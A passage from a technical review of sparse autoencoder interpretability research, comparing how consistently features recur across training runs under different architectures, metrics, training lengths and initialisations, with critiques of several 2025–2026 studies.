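These results weaken the case for discarding every unstable feature. In the earlier Bayes example, instability was strong evidence against a component only when true sources were nearly always stable, and that condition fails if a single run misses many meaningful features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

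### An average similarity of 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues consider this conclusion too pessimistic in *Position* (2025). They argue that good agreement between runs is already possible with the right architecture and settings, and that it should be a priority because researchers who have spent months interpreting one dictionary would otherwise have to start again with the next. In the conference version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they ask researchers to report consistency as a standard measure alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

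Their score is the average absolute cosine similarity between the atoms of two runs under the best one-to-one matching:

score = (1/n) · max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) sums over the n matched pairs and takes the maximum over all possible matchings. It does not use the encoder or a threshold.

Song and colleagues trained seven kinds of autoencoder on 500 million tokens, using three seeds per kind for Pythia-160M and two for Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the matching scores for five of the kinds. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens instead of the number for each token. Gated autoencoders compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and JumpReLU learns a minimum activation for each feature.

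| Architecture | Pythia-160M, 16,384 features | Gemma-2-2B, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

These scores are best cases, because Song and colleagues tried six levels of sparsity for each architecture and kept the one with the highest matching score. On Pythia, the best k for TopK was 20, the smallest value they tried, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that a larger k lowers the overlap.

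Common features were more consistent than rare ones. In the TopK autoencoders on Pythia, features that were active on fewer than 2.4 of every million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most common features. Features in the rarest group had at most about 1,200 examples to learn from during training. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern. The most frequently active features were found in all runs, but many unshared features were also active often.

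Song and colleagues also checked whether similar directions have similar meanings. GPT-4.1 explained each feature in a sample of matched pairs, then rated the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.7. There were exceptions, such as two features for the word "yellow" that were rated 9 despite a cosine between 0.34 and 0.58. Two features can therefore do much the same thing even if their cosine is well below 0.7.

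### Why 0.80 and 42% are not comparable

The first figure is an average similarity, and the second is a share of features above a threshold. Suppose that 42% of the matched pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the other 58% have 0.69. The average is

0.42 × 0.95 + 0.58 × 0.69 ≈ 0.80,

yet only 42% of the features pass a threshold of 0.7. If instead 80% of the pairs are identical and the other 20% are perpendicular, the average is again 0.80, but 80% of the features pass.

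Paulo and Belrose's definition is also stricter because it requires agreement between the encoders and treats opposite directions as different.

The different measures still do not explain the whole gap, because Song and colleagues' autoencoders probably agreed more than Paulo and Belrose's by either measure. In Song and colleagues' TopK autoencoders on Pythia, 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Paulo and Belrose's average was 0.72 even for the pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed, so the average over all their features must be lower.

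Several differences in the set-up could explain why the results differ. Song and colleagues used half as many features and chose k to maximise agreement. They also trained on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of the model adds its output, while Paulo and Belrose trained on the output of one feedforward network. The difference in training length should have had the opposite effect, since Paulo and Belrose used 16 times as many tokens and found that longer training increases the overlap. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time between the two set-ups.

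### Testing the score against known atoms

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Song and colleagues tested their score on artificial data. They drew 16 random atoms in eight dimensions and made each of 50,000 data points by combining three of them with random weights. They then trained autoencoders with 16 features, using five seeds, and compared the learned atoms with the true ones and with each other.

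A TopK autoencoder recovered the true atoms with an average similarity of 0.97, but a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty reached only 0.63. During training, the similarity between runs followed nearly the same curve as the similarity to the true atoms. Song and colleagues conclude that agreement between runs can serve as a proxy for similarity to the true atoms when those atoms are unknown.

The L1 autoencoder's low score was hardly better than chance, because two unrelated sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions would already score about 0.6 after one-to-one matching. This result may not apply to L1 training in general, because the true weights in the test could be negative, which a ReLU feature cannot represent. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' theoretical analysis keeps the sign of each weight. If the TopK encoder in the experiment did too, the comparison was unfair to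 the L1 autoencoder.

The two kinds of similarity diverged when the number of features was wrong. With 160 features for 80 true atoms, the similarity to the truth was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. Song and colleagues explain this by redundancy, since several learned atoms can match the same true atom well and each run ends up with a different selection. The comparison with the truth also averages over only the best 80 features, while the comparison between runs averages over all 160. An autoencoder can therefore find every true atom and still look unstable because of its surplus features.

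With 80 features for 800 true atoms, both scores were low, at 0.75 against the true atoms and 0.60 between runs. This case is probably closer to a language model, which may represent far more concepts than the autoencoder has features. When Song and colleagues made some groups of atoms more common than others, the common groups got more than their share of features. The number of features grew roughly with the 1.4th power of a group's frequency, so a group twice as common got about 2.6 times as many. Rare groups had too few features to represent all their atoms, which may explain why rare features differ more between runs.

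These tests support the score only for data that are sparse combinations of atoms. On other data, different runs could find the same wrong features, such as the principal component that lies between two sources.

### Is TopK less stable than L1 training?

Paulo and Belrose found that on GPT-2, ReLU and gated autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty shared more features between seeds than TopK autoencoders did, even when controlling for sparsity. Earlier studies had reported that ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their features, though with smaller dictionaries. Song and colleagues found the opposite ordering on both of their models, where TopK ranked first and ReLU with L1 ranked last. They also cite the 30% overlap on Llama 3 8B as a result for standard L1 autoencoders, but Paulo and Belrose obtained it with TopK.

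Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect TopK to be stable. If every code with k active features comes back unchanged when decoded and encoded again, then two different codes cannot produce the same activations, because the encoder returns only one code for each input. This is the spark condition. When it holds, reconstruction is perfect and there is enough data, Hillar and Sommer's theorem implies that any two TopK autoencoders learn the same dictionary.

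Real autoencoders always leave some reconstruction error and are trained on far fewer tokens than the theorem requires. The argument therefore shows that TopK can be stable in an ideal case, but not that it is more stable than L1 training in practice.

Inactive features offer a simpler explanation for Song and colleagues' ranking. A feature that never activates receives no training signal, so its atom stays close to its random starting direction. Two such atoms from different seeds match only by chance, with a similarity of about 0.14 on Pythia. Song and colleagues found more inactive or almost inactive features in the L1 autoencoders than in the TopK ones, and they point out that these features lower the average.

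If the active features of both kinds were equally consistent, about half of the L1 features on Pythia would have to be inactive to lower the score from 0.82 to 0.47. On Gemma, about a third would be enough. Song and colleagues do not give the exact share of inactive features, so these may explain all of the difference or only part of it. A score for active features alone and a count of inactive ones would show which.

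The two experiments also differ in how they treat sparsity. Paulo and Belrose compared architectures at similar sparsity, which is better for finding out whether the activation function causes instability. Song and colleagues compared each architecture at its own most consistent setting, which is closer to the choice users face when they can choose the sparsity. The L1 recipes differ too, since Song and colleagues did not hold the atoms at length one. For now, the evidence does not support a general ranking of architectures, though a 96-run study of GPT-2, covered in the next section, adds another comparison.

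### Good reconstruction comes before stable features

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how agreement depends on the amount of data by training autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and comparing each with a reference trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature and their threshold of 0.7. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. The "same partner" columns show how often the encoder and decoder matchings give a feature the same partner, however low the similarity.

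| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU with L1: same partner | ReLU with L1: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Reconstruction improved much earlier. Ghosh and colleagues measured how well Gemma could still predict the next word when the autoencoder's output replaced the original activations. In one ReLU autoencoder with 16,384 features, the score was already 0.993 with 5 million tokens, compared with 0.995 for the reference. An analyst who stops training when reconstruction levels off may therefore get features that would have changed considerably with more training.

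Features can differ between seeds because many dictionaries reconstruct the same activations almost equally well. Ghosh and colleagues prove that autoencoders trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features under four conditions. The two that matter here are that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique. More data alone doesn't guarantee either condition. The theorem resembles the k-means result, in which clusterings of large samples also agreed when the optimum was unique.

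The table may overstate the effect of data on agreement, because the runs with more data may also have trained for more steps. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each selected activation only once. With their batches of 2,048, one pass through 5 million activations takes only about 2,400 steps, while one pass through 500 million takes about 244,000.

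These percentages also can't be compared directly with the 42% on Pythia, because Ghosh and colleagues compared a small run with a large one, not two equally large runs with different seeds. The two runs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs of matched features, the feature has the same number in both autoencoders (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). If the starting weights were independent, the chance of a matched pair sharing a number would be at most 1 in 16,000, since each autoencoder has at least 16,384 features.

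Starting both autoencoders from the same weights would make them agree more than independent runs would, and it could raise agreement especially for L1 training. Features that never become active would keep the same starting direction in both autoencoders and count as shared, which they would not with different seeds. The higher figures for ReLU are therefore weak support for Paulo and Belrose's side of the dispute. Training with several seeds at each data budget would separate the effect of the data from that of the starting weights.

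## What stable and unstable sparse autoencoder features turn out to be

ICASSO scores each component separately, whereas most comparisons of sparse autoencoders give one score for a whole pair of runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) scored each feature and then examined how features that recur differ from those that do not.

### A reappearance rate for every feature

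Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, a small language model. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, with 64 active on any token. All of them used the same billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights, so the experiment measures algorithmic reliability.

One run serves as the anchor. An anchor feature's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 runs that contain an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own atom. Several anchor features may match the same atom, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matched features.

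The other runs are independent of each other, so the number of runs with a match follows a binomial distribution. If a feature's true rate is p and there are N other runs, the estimate has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N)

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its estimated rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The table shows how much coarser these labels would be with 5 other runs instead of 95.

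| | 5 other runs | 95 other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error for a true rate of 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Matches needed to count as stable | 5 | 91 |
| Chance that a feature with a true rate of 0.75 counts as stable | 24% | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| Most matches an unstable feature can have | 0 | 4 |
| Chance that a feature with a true rate of 0.2 counts as unstable | 33% | About 1 in 100,000 |

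Five runs are enough to estimate the average rate over thousands of features, but not to label individual ones.

Over the 95 comparisons, the distribution of the features' recurrence rates had two peaks. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable, and the mean rate was about 0.75. If every feature had a true rate of 0.75, nearly all the estimates would lie between 0.66 and 0.84, so the features do differ in how often they recur. The mean is well above the 42% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia, but they also required the encoder directions to match.

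### Letter patterns and phrases

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Even 0.18% of a billion tokens is 1.8 million examples, so a typical unstable feature did not lack training data.

Gerasimov and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B explain what each feature responds to, and scored the explanations much as Paulo and Belrose had. Perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. The table shows how often certain words occurred in explanations that scored above 0.7.

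| Word in the explanation | Rate below 0.05 | Rate from 0.05 to 0.10 | Rate of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 32.0% |

Unstable features tended to respond to the surface form of words. For example, one was active on words starting with "Tro". Stable features more often responded to the role of words in a sentence, such as reflexive pronouns or the phrase "so as to". The difference was clear enough for GPT-5 to sort 100 features into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy from their explanations alone.

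The middle column covers only 220 features, but they already differ clearly from features that recur less often. The features that almost never recur may therefore be a distinct group rather than the lower end of a gradual scale.

An explanation that mentions a substring is still weak evidence that a feature is unstable, because there are far more stable features. The figures in the table come from 1,020 features with a rate below 0.05 and 6,547 with a rate of at least 0.95, so the word "substring" occurs in the explanations of about 400 unstable features and 740 stable ones.

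### What happens when features are removed

Gerasimov and colleagues also measured how much the two groups contribute. They compared the effect of removing a random set of stable features from the reconstruction with the effect of removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number more than makes up for unstable features being active less often, since four of them are active on 0.72% of tokens in total, compared with 0.44% for one stable feature.

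Removing the unstable features hardly changed the explained variance, the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Removing a quarter as many stable features lowered it substantially more. The effects on GPT-2's next-token predictions were similar when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. As a group, then, the stable features carry more of the information that GPT-2's later layers use.

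Random sets can miss a few features with very large effects. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked at such features in five models whose activations vary much more in some directions than in others. On average, two runs shared 47% to 63% of all their features, but only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important ones. The cause was massive activations, a few values far larger than the rest. Each run used a different set of features to cover the first principal component. In such models, keeping only stable features would discard many of the most important features.

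### More training and other architectures

Longer training reduced the instability of the GPT-2 features but did not remove it. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off near 8%, while the share of stable features kept rising, but at a slowing rate.

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu found a similar limit in a small network trained on arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the similarity between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, about 2.4 times the level for random dictionaries. Agreement between the atoms' directions may also overstate the progress. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, longer training makes the atoms more similar across runs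 before it makes the features' activations and effects more similar.

Architecture made a larger difference than more training. Gerasimov and colleagues compared five kinds of autoencoder, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. One of them, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to work with several numbers of active features.

| Architecture | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
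|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

These results support Paulo and Belrose against Song and colleagues in the dispute over L1 training and TopK. They also fit the suggestion that inactive features lowered Song and colleagues' L1 scores, because Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra training term that revives such features.

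Gerasimov and colleagues describe the choice between L1 and TopK as a trade-off, because L1 training gives more stable features but reconstructs the activations less well with a similar number of active features. But poorer reconstruction alone doesn't explain L1's greater stability. The L1 autoencoder with 91 active features and the TopK autoencoder with 32 explain nearly the same amount of variance, but the TopK one has about nine times as many unstable features. The JumpReLU autoencoder with 93 active features reconstructs the activations as well as the TopK one with 80 and has a third as many unstable features.

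The share of unstable features also depends on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. With TopK autoencoders of 16,384 features, it was 22% in layer 4 of GPT-2, 3% in layer 10 and 0.5% in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. Quadrupling the number of features reduced the share to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

### Unstable features in a recurring subspace

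A feature may not recur in other runs because they have nothing like it, or because they represent the same part of the activation space with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues compared these possibilities by studying the unstable features as a group.

They first measured how many dimensions the atoms occupy, using the effective rank. This is calculated from the singular values of the matrix of atoms, which show how strongly the atoms extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If pₖ is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them, the effective rank is

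exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

The effective rank of a set of atoms equals r when the atoms are spread equally over r perpendicular directions. In sets of equal size, it was about 500 of the 768 dimensions (65%) for unstable atoms and about 620 (81%) for stable ones. The unstable atoms still occupy a large part of the space, although Gerasimov and colleagues call their subspace lower-rank.

They then found that the main directions of the unstable atoms in one run captured almost as much of another run's unstable atoms as of the first run's own. The subspace spanned by these directions therefore recurs across runs even though the individual atoms do not, much as unstable ICA components can span a stable plane.

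As further evidence, a simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their atoms in one run worked almost as well on atoms from another run. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it found with the share of its "unstable" labels that were correct, was about 0.7. Labelling every feature unstable would have scored about 0.2.

An experiment in particle physics shows that such groups can matter to a network. Neeraj and Sarkar (2026), in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, studied a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. They trained each of several autoencoders three times and removed all the features whose activity followed the mass of the jet. In every run, this lowered the network's accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 1.7 points for random groups of features with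 similar activity. Removing other groups also had similar effects across runs, but at most 15% of the features in any of these groups had a close match in another run's group. Most of the groups instead spanned subspaces that were partly shared between runs.

### A synthetic model with a plane of atoms

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a crowded subspace could cause the instability by building artificial data from known atoms. Of 100 atoms in 32 dimensions, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight atoms. The features for the first 80 atoms reappeared in nearly every run and closely matched the true atoms. The features for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched less well, but the subspaces they spanned were more similar between runs than chance would explain.

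Uniqueness theory predicts this difference, since the 20 atoms that share a plane violate the spark condition.

Rotation within the plane may not be the whole explanation, though. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so a random direction in a plane matches a given one about 25% of the time, which is the observed rate. But this calculation assumes that each feature has only one candidate to match. With 20 candidates spread around the plane, almost every feature would have a match. Either the comparison paired each feature with one candidate, or many of the learned features lay partly outside the plane.

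The data also contained information about the true atoms in the plane that the autoencoder had missed. Gerasimov and colleagues took data points on which exactly one unstable feature was active and replaced that feature's contribution with whatever the other features had left unexplained. Grouping the results into 20 clusters brought the estimated atoms much closer to the true ones. The method is not yet practical, because it requires knowing the number of atoms in the plane, and using its results in the autoencoder did not improve the reconstruction.

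The synthetic model shows that a crowded subspace is enough to make features unstable, but not that crowding is why GPT-2's features are unstable, and Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms may contribute. A plane is also very different from a subspace with an effective rank of about 500.

Some unstable features may instead lie in directions where the activations vary little, so errors there barely increase the autoencoder's loss. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a training objective that gives such directions more weight. It reduced instability, as this explanation predicts, but made reconstruction much worse.

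Even if the subspace recurs, a researcher cannot assume that an edit made with one run will work with another. Li removed single features from vision models and tried to reproduce each effect with a weighted combination of all the features from another run. In each of three settings, this worked for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 features without a close match. Rotated axes would give this result, as they do in ICA when an analyst removes only one of two components that share a stable plane.

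### Concepts that do not fit a single direction

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, explain why a language model might contain such crowded subspaces. Many concepts vary continuously, and a model may represent them along curves or surfaces instead of single directions. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie around a loop, and ages, temperatures and colours also form smooth shapes. Gradually moving an activation from the typical position for "Wednesday" to the one for "Thursday" also changed the model's output gradually, so the model uses these shapes.

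An autoencoder can represent such a shape in two ways. A few features can span the space that contains it, so that the same features are active at every point and only their strengths change. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. Or each feature can cover one stretch of the shape, which they call tiling. The axes of a space can rotate, and tiles can shift along a curve, without making the solution worse, so two runs can give different features that describe the same concept equally well.

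To see which solution autoencoders find, Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds on Llama's activations. They got a mixture they call dilution, in which many overlapping features each represent part of the shape. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Even the best small groups needed far more features than the shape had dimensions.

The tiling account can also explain the unstable features only if few features cover each curve or the shapes extend in more dimensions. Suppose n features divide a circle equally, and a second run places its features halfway between them. The nearest features from the two runs are then 180°/n apart. With eight features per run, their cosine is 0.92, so all would count as recurring at a threshold of 0.7. With three, the cosine is 0.5, so none would. Bhalla and colleagues offer their account as an explanation of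 earlier findings of instability. Testing it would require finding the features that represent one concept in many runs and checking whether they cover the same shape.

Such a test should not group features by how similar their atoms are, because Bhalla and colleagues found that atoms belonging to the same concept need not point in similar directions. Whether features were active together, or clearly tended not to be, was a better sign that they belonged to the same concept.

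### A network that has learned nothing

Stability could also come from the autoencoder or from simple properties of text, without reflecting anything the language model has learned. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of matching thresholds, the share of stable features fell sharply and most features became unstable. But the automatic explanations could still score highly, so one could not have told from their scores that the network was untrained.

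Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, had already found this weakness in explanation scores. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model received an explanation of each feature and judged whether the highlighted words in a text matched it. In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. The scores fell close to chance only when each occurrence of a word entered the network as a new random vector.

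In the ordinary random networks, the same word always enters as the same vector, and the random layers preserve some of this information. Many features therefore responded to a single word, such as "small" or "papers", and were easy to explain. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores are not evidence of learned computation, but they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

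*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar control to the autoencoder itself. Autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for automatic explanations, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Reappearance rates thus separated the trained GPT-2 from the random one much better than explanation scores did. The random network's activations could still have structure despite its low rates. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, roughly three times the number of features in each autoencoder. If most features represent single tokens, they may represent a different subset of tokens in each run.

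High reappearance rates can also occur without the structure a researcher is looking for. Neeraj and Sarkar shuffled each of the 128 entries of the activation vectors separately, destroying the relationships between them. In the earlier of two layers, 22% of the features learned from the shuffled data had a close match in another run, compared with 6% for the real activations. Shuffling makes every entry an independent source, as it does with the channels of an EEG recording, so different runs find the same axes. Features of the trained network recurred only 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points more often than those of an untrained one. The study used a stricter threshold of 0.9 and only three runs, but the clear contrast in GPT-2 evidently does not extend to every network.

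The conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* calls stability a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The result from the random GPT-2 supports using stability to check a whole dictionary, because an autoencoder with almost no stable features has probably found little that the model learned. It does not support using stability to decide which individual features the model uses, because training can leave consistent patterns in the activations that later layers ignore.

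A feature's direction can also recur in another run without having the same effect. Li tested pairs of features from different runs whose encoder and decoder directions both matched closely. Depending on the model and layer, removing one feature had nearly the same effect as removing its partner in 59% to 89% of these pairs. Even a matching effect shows only that the two features are interchangeable, so showing that the model uses a stable feature still requires intervening on it.

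### Building a dictionary from recurring features

If many features recur, they can be collected from several runs, much as ICASSO collects components. Gerasimov and colleagues went through the features of several autoencoders and kept each one only if its cosine similarity with every feature already kept was below 0.7. They then measured how often each remaining feature recurred across the source runs, initialized a new autoencoder with the 16,384 that recurred most often, and trained it briefly on about two million tokens.

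The new dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. A dictionary built from the features with the lowest rates did worse than one given the same brief training from random weights. Stable features dominated the selection after only a modest number of source runs.

Results on standard benchmarks were mixed, and the differences were small. The score for automatic explanations rose from 0.82 to 0.85, and the accuracy of predicting a concept from a single feature rose from 0.66 to 0.67. Two scores for how selectively features can be used to remove information from a model fell, from 0.27 to 0.26 and from 0.11 to 0.09.

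After the brief training, some features in the new dictionary had lower reappearance rates than before. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions help with reconstruction. An autoencoder that starts from stable features may therefore become less stable with longer training.

The method avoids the loss of reconstruction quality that came with L1 training, but it requires several complete runs. Its results also depend on the order of the features, because it keeps the first of several similar features even if another is closer to the centre of the group, a problem that ICASSO's centrotype avoids. Since the method selects features for their high reappearance rates, those rates are not independent evidence that the new dictionary is reproducible. A stronger test would build two dictionaries from separate sets of runs and measure how many features they share.

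## Making dictionaries agree across runs, and checking that the agreement means something

One way to get a more repeatable dictionary is to pool the features that recur. Another is to change the autoencoder so that separate runs agree in the first place. Researchers have proposed several such changes, and most report higher similarity between runs. But starting every run from the same weights is enough to produce high similarity without improving anything, just as a fixed start reduced FastICA's variation on EEG data to zero. How strongly higher similarity supports a claim of improved stability therefore depends on how different the runs were at the start.

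### Atoms made from data points

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders four times on activations of the vision model DINOv2. After one-to-one matching, the atoms of two runs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.54. Fel and colleagues interpret this as roughly half of the concepts recurring and half being new, but the average would be the same if every atom had a mediocre match.

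They suspect that the atoms have too much freedom. Let A be the data, Z the codes and D the dictionary, with one data point, code or atom per row. Each training step changes D in proportion to

ZᵀA − ZᵀZD

The first term moves atoms towards the data points on which they are active. The second depends on the current dictionary, and therefore on the random start. If the second term dominates, runs with different starts may learn different dictionaries.

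Their remedy comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method from 1994. Every atom must be a weighted average of data points, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1:

D = WA

Each row of W contains the weights for one atom. With three data points in a plane, for example, every atom would have to lie inside the triangle they form. With hundreds of millions of activations, W would be far too large, so Fel and colleagues first group the data into 32,000 clusters with k-means and average the cluster centres C instead. A relaxed version also gives each atom a small free offset, whose length cannot exceed a limit δ:

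D = WC + Λ

On DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the similarity between runs from 0.54 to 0.93, and it explained almost as much variance as TopK (89.3% compared with 89.5%).

The relaxed version also did better on tests that do not involve stability. In one, each image contained four objects from a set of 9 to 20, and the test checked whether some feature indicated each object's presence. The relaxed version was right 94% to 96% of the time, depending on the vision model, and TopK was right 81% to 83% of the time. Answering "absent" every time would score between 56% and 80%, so TopK had learned little about the objects.

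The theoretical case for stability is much weaker. Fel and colleagues prove an upper limit on the distance between two archetypal dictionaries, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. For two runs on the same n data points of length one, with k atoms each, the limit is 2√(kn). But each atom is a weighted average of those points, so its length is at most one, and two such dictionaries can never be more than 2√k apart. The proven limit is √n times larger, so it would hold even if the two runs had nothing in common.

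### One starting dictionary for every run

The code that Fel and colleagues published initially sets W to the identity matrix, so each atom starts out equal to the corresponding cluster centre. If all runs use the same cluster centres, their dictionaries are identical before training begins, and only the encoder weights and the order of the data differ.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tested whether the agreement came from the constraint on the atoms or from this shared start. They used the public example code, which takes DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits, and repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M. The table gives the distance between two runs, defined as one minus the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, so lower values mean closer agreement.

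| Autoencoder | Starting dictionary | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia: distance | Pythia: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | Shared | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK | Shared | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

An ordinary TopK autoencoder with the shared start agreed more closely across runs than the archetypal one. The constraint was therefore not necessary for the agreement, and in this experiment it worsened both agreement and reconstruction. Brzozowski and Chung also switched off the constraint inside the archetypal autoencoder and got exactly the numbers in the last row. This checks their code but adds no further evidence, because the two programs then perform the same calculation.

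Brzozowski and Chung tested the remaining case, an archetypal autoencoder with random starts, in a separate experiment on Pythia-160M with 4,096 features and 50 million tokens. Throughout training, they measured the distance from each atom to the nearest atom of the other run. The archetypal runs began 0.88 apart, about the distance expected between unrelated directions, and ended 0.35 apart. Ordinary TopK runs with random starts ended 0.17 apart. For archetypal runs with the shared start, the distance stayed close to zero throughout.

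The random start may have put the archetypal autoencoder at a disadvantage. Brzozowski and Chung drew the weights in W at random, and if an atom's weights are spread over thousands of cluster centres, the atom begins close to the average of all the centres. A fairer test would give each run its own k-means clustering, with a different seed and a different sample of the data. Since k-means often gets stuck in local optima, this would also show how much the clustering varies.

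Brzozowski and Chung also acknowledge that they used one class of images and one layer of one language model, did not try other settings, and cannot rule out that longer training would change the ranking. They leave open whether the constraint has benefits other than stability. Their results therefore do not contradict the test with four objects per image, though the k-means start might explain part of that result too.

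### Agreement at the end and convergence

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish two meanings of "stability". One is agreement between runs at the end of training. The other, which they call stabilisation, is convergence, in which runs begin far apart and move towards each other. Only convergence is evidence that the data determine the dictionary, because runs that began at the same point may have stayed near it.

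To tell them apart, they plot the distance between runs against training time. If the runs are converging, the curve starts at the level expected by chance and falls. A curve that starts at zero cannot fall, so it can't be used to test convergence. As with ICA, even convergence doesn't prove that the atoms are genuine.

Published similarity scores are hard to compare partly because the studies varied different things, as Brzozowski and Chung's survey of three of them found.

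| Study | Starting dictionary | Order of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Different in each run | Same in every run |
| Song and colleagues | Different in each run | Same in every run |
| Fel and colleagues, archetypal autoencoders | Same in every run | Different in each run |

Fel and colleagues' ordinary TopK autoencoders did not have the shared start, so the setups behind the 0.54 and the 0.93 differed in two ways. The 0.93 mainly shows that a different data order and a different encoder start do not move the atoms far from their common starting point. That can help someone who wants a fixed set of reference directions, but it is little evidence of whether another starting point would have led to the same set.

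### Why uncentred activations look alike

Cosine similarity compares directions as seen from the origin, which causes a problem if the average activation is far from it. Suppose the average has length 3, and each cluster centre differs from it by a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. Every centre then has length 5. If the differences of two centres are themselves perpendicular, the centres have a cosine of 9/25 = 0.36, even though they share nothing except the average. If the differences have a cosine of c, the cosine of the centres is

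(9 + 16c)/25

A similarity of 0.5 becomes 0.68, and a threshold of 0.7 admits pairs whose similarity without the average is only 0.53.

Real activations are close to this example. Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine of 0.362 between cluster centres in layer 6 of Pythia-160M, and 0.002 after they subtracted the average activation. On DINOv2, centring reduced it from 0.298 to about zero. Archetypal atoms inherit the offset because they are averages of cluster centres, but the atoms of an ordinary autoencoder don't necessarily have it. On uncentred data, the same score can therefore mean less for an archetypal autoencoder than for an ordinary one. All the ablation results above come from centred data.

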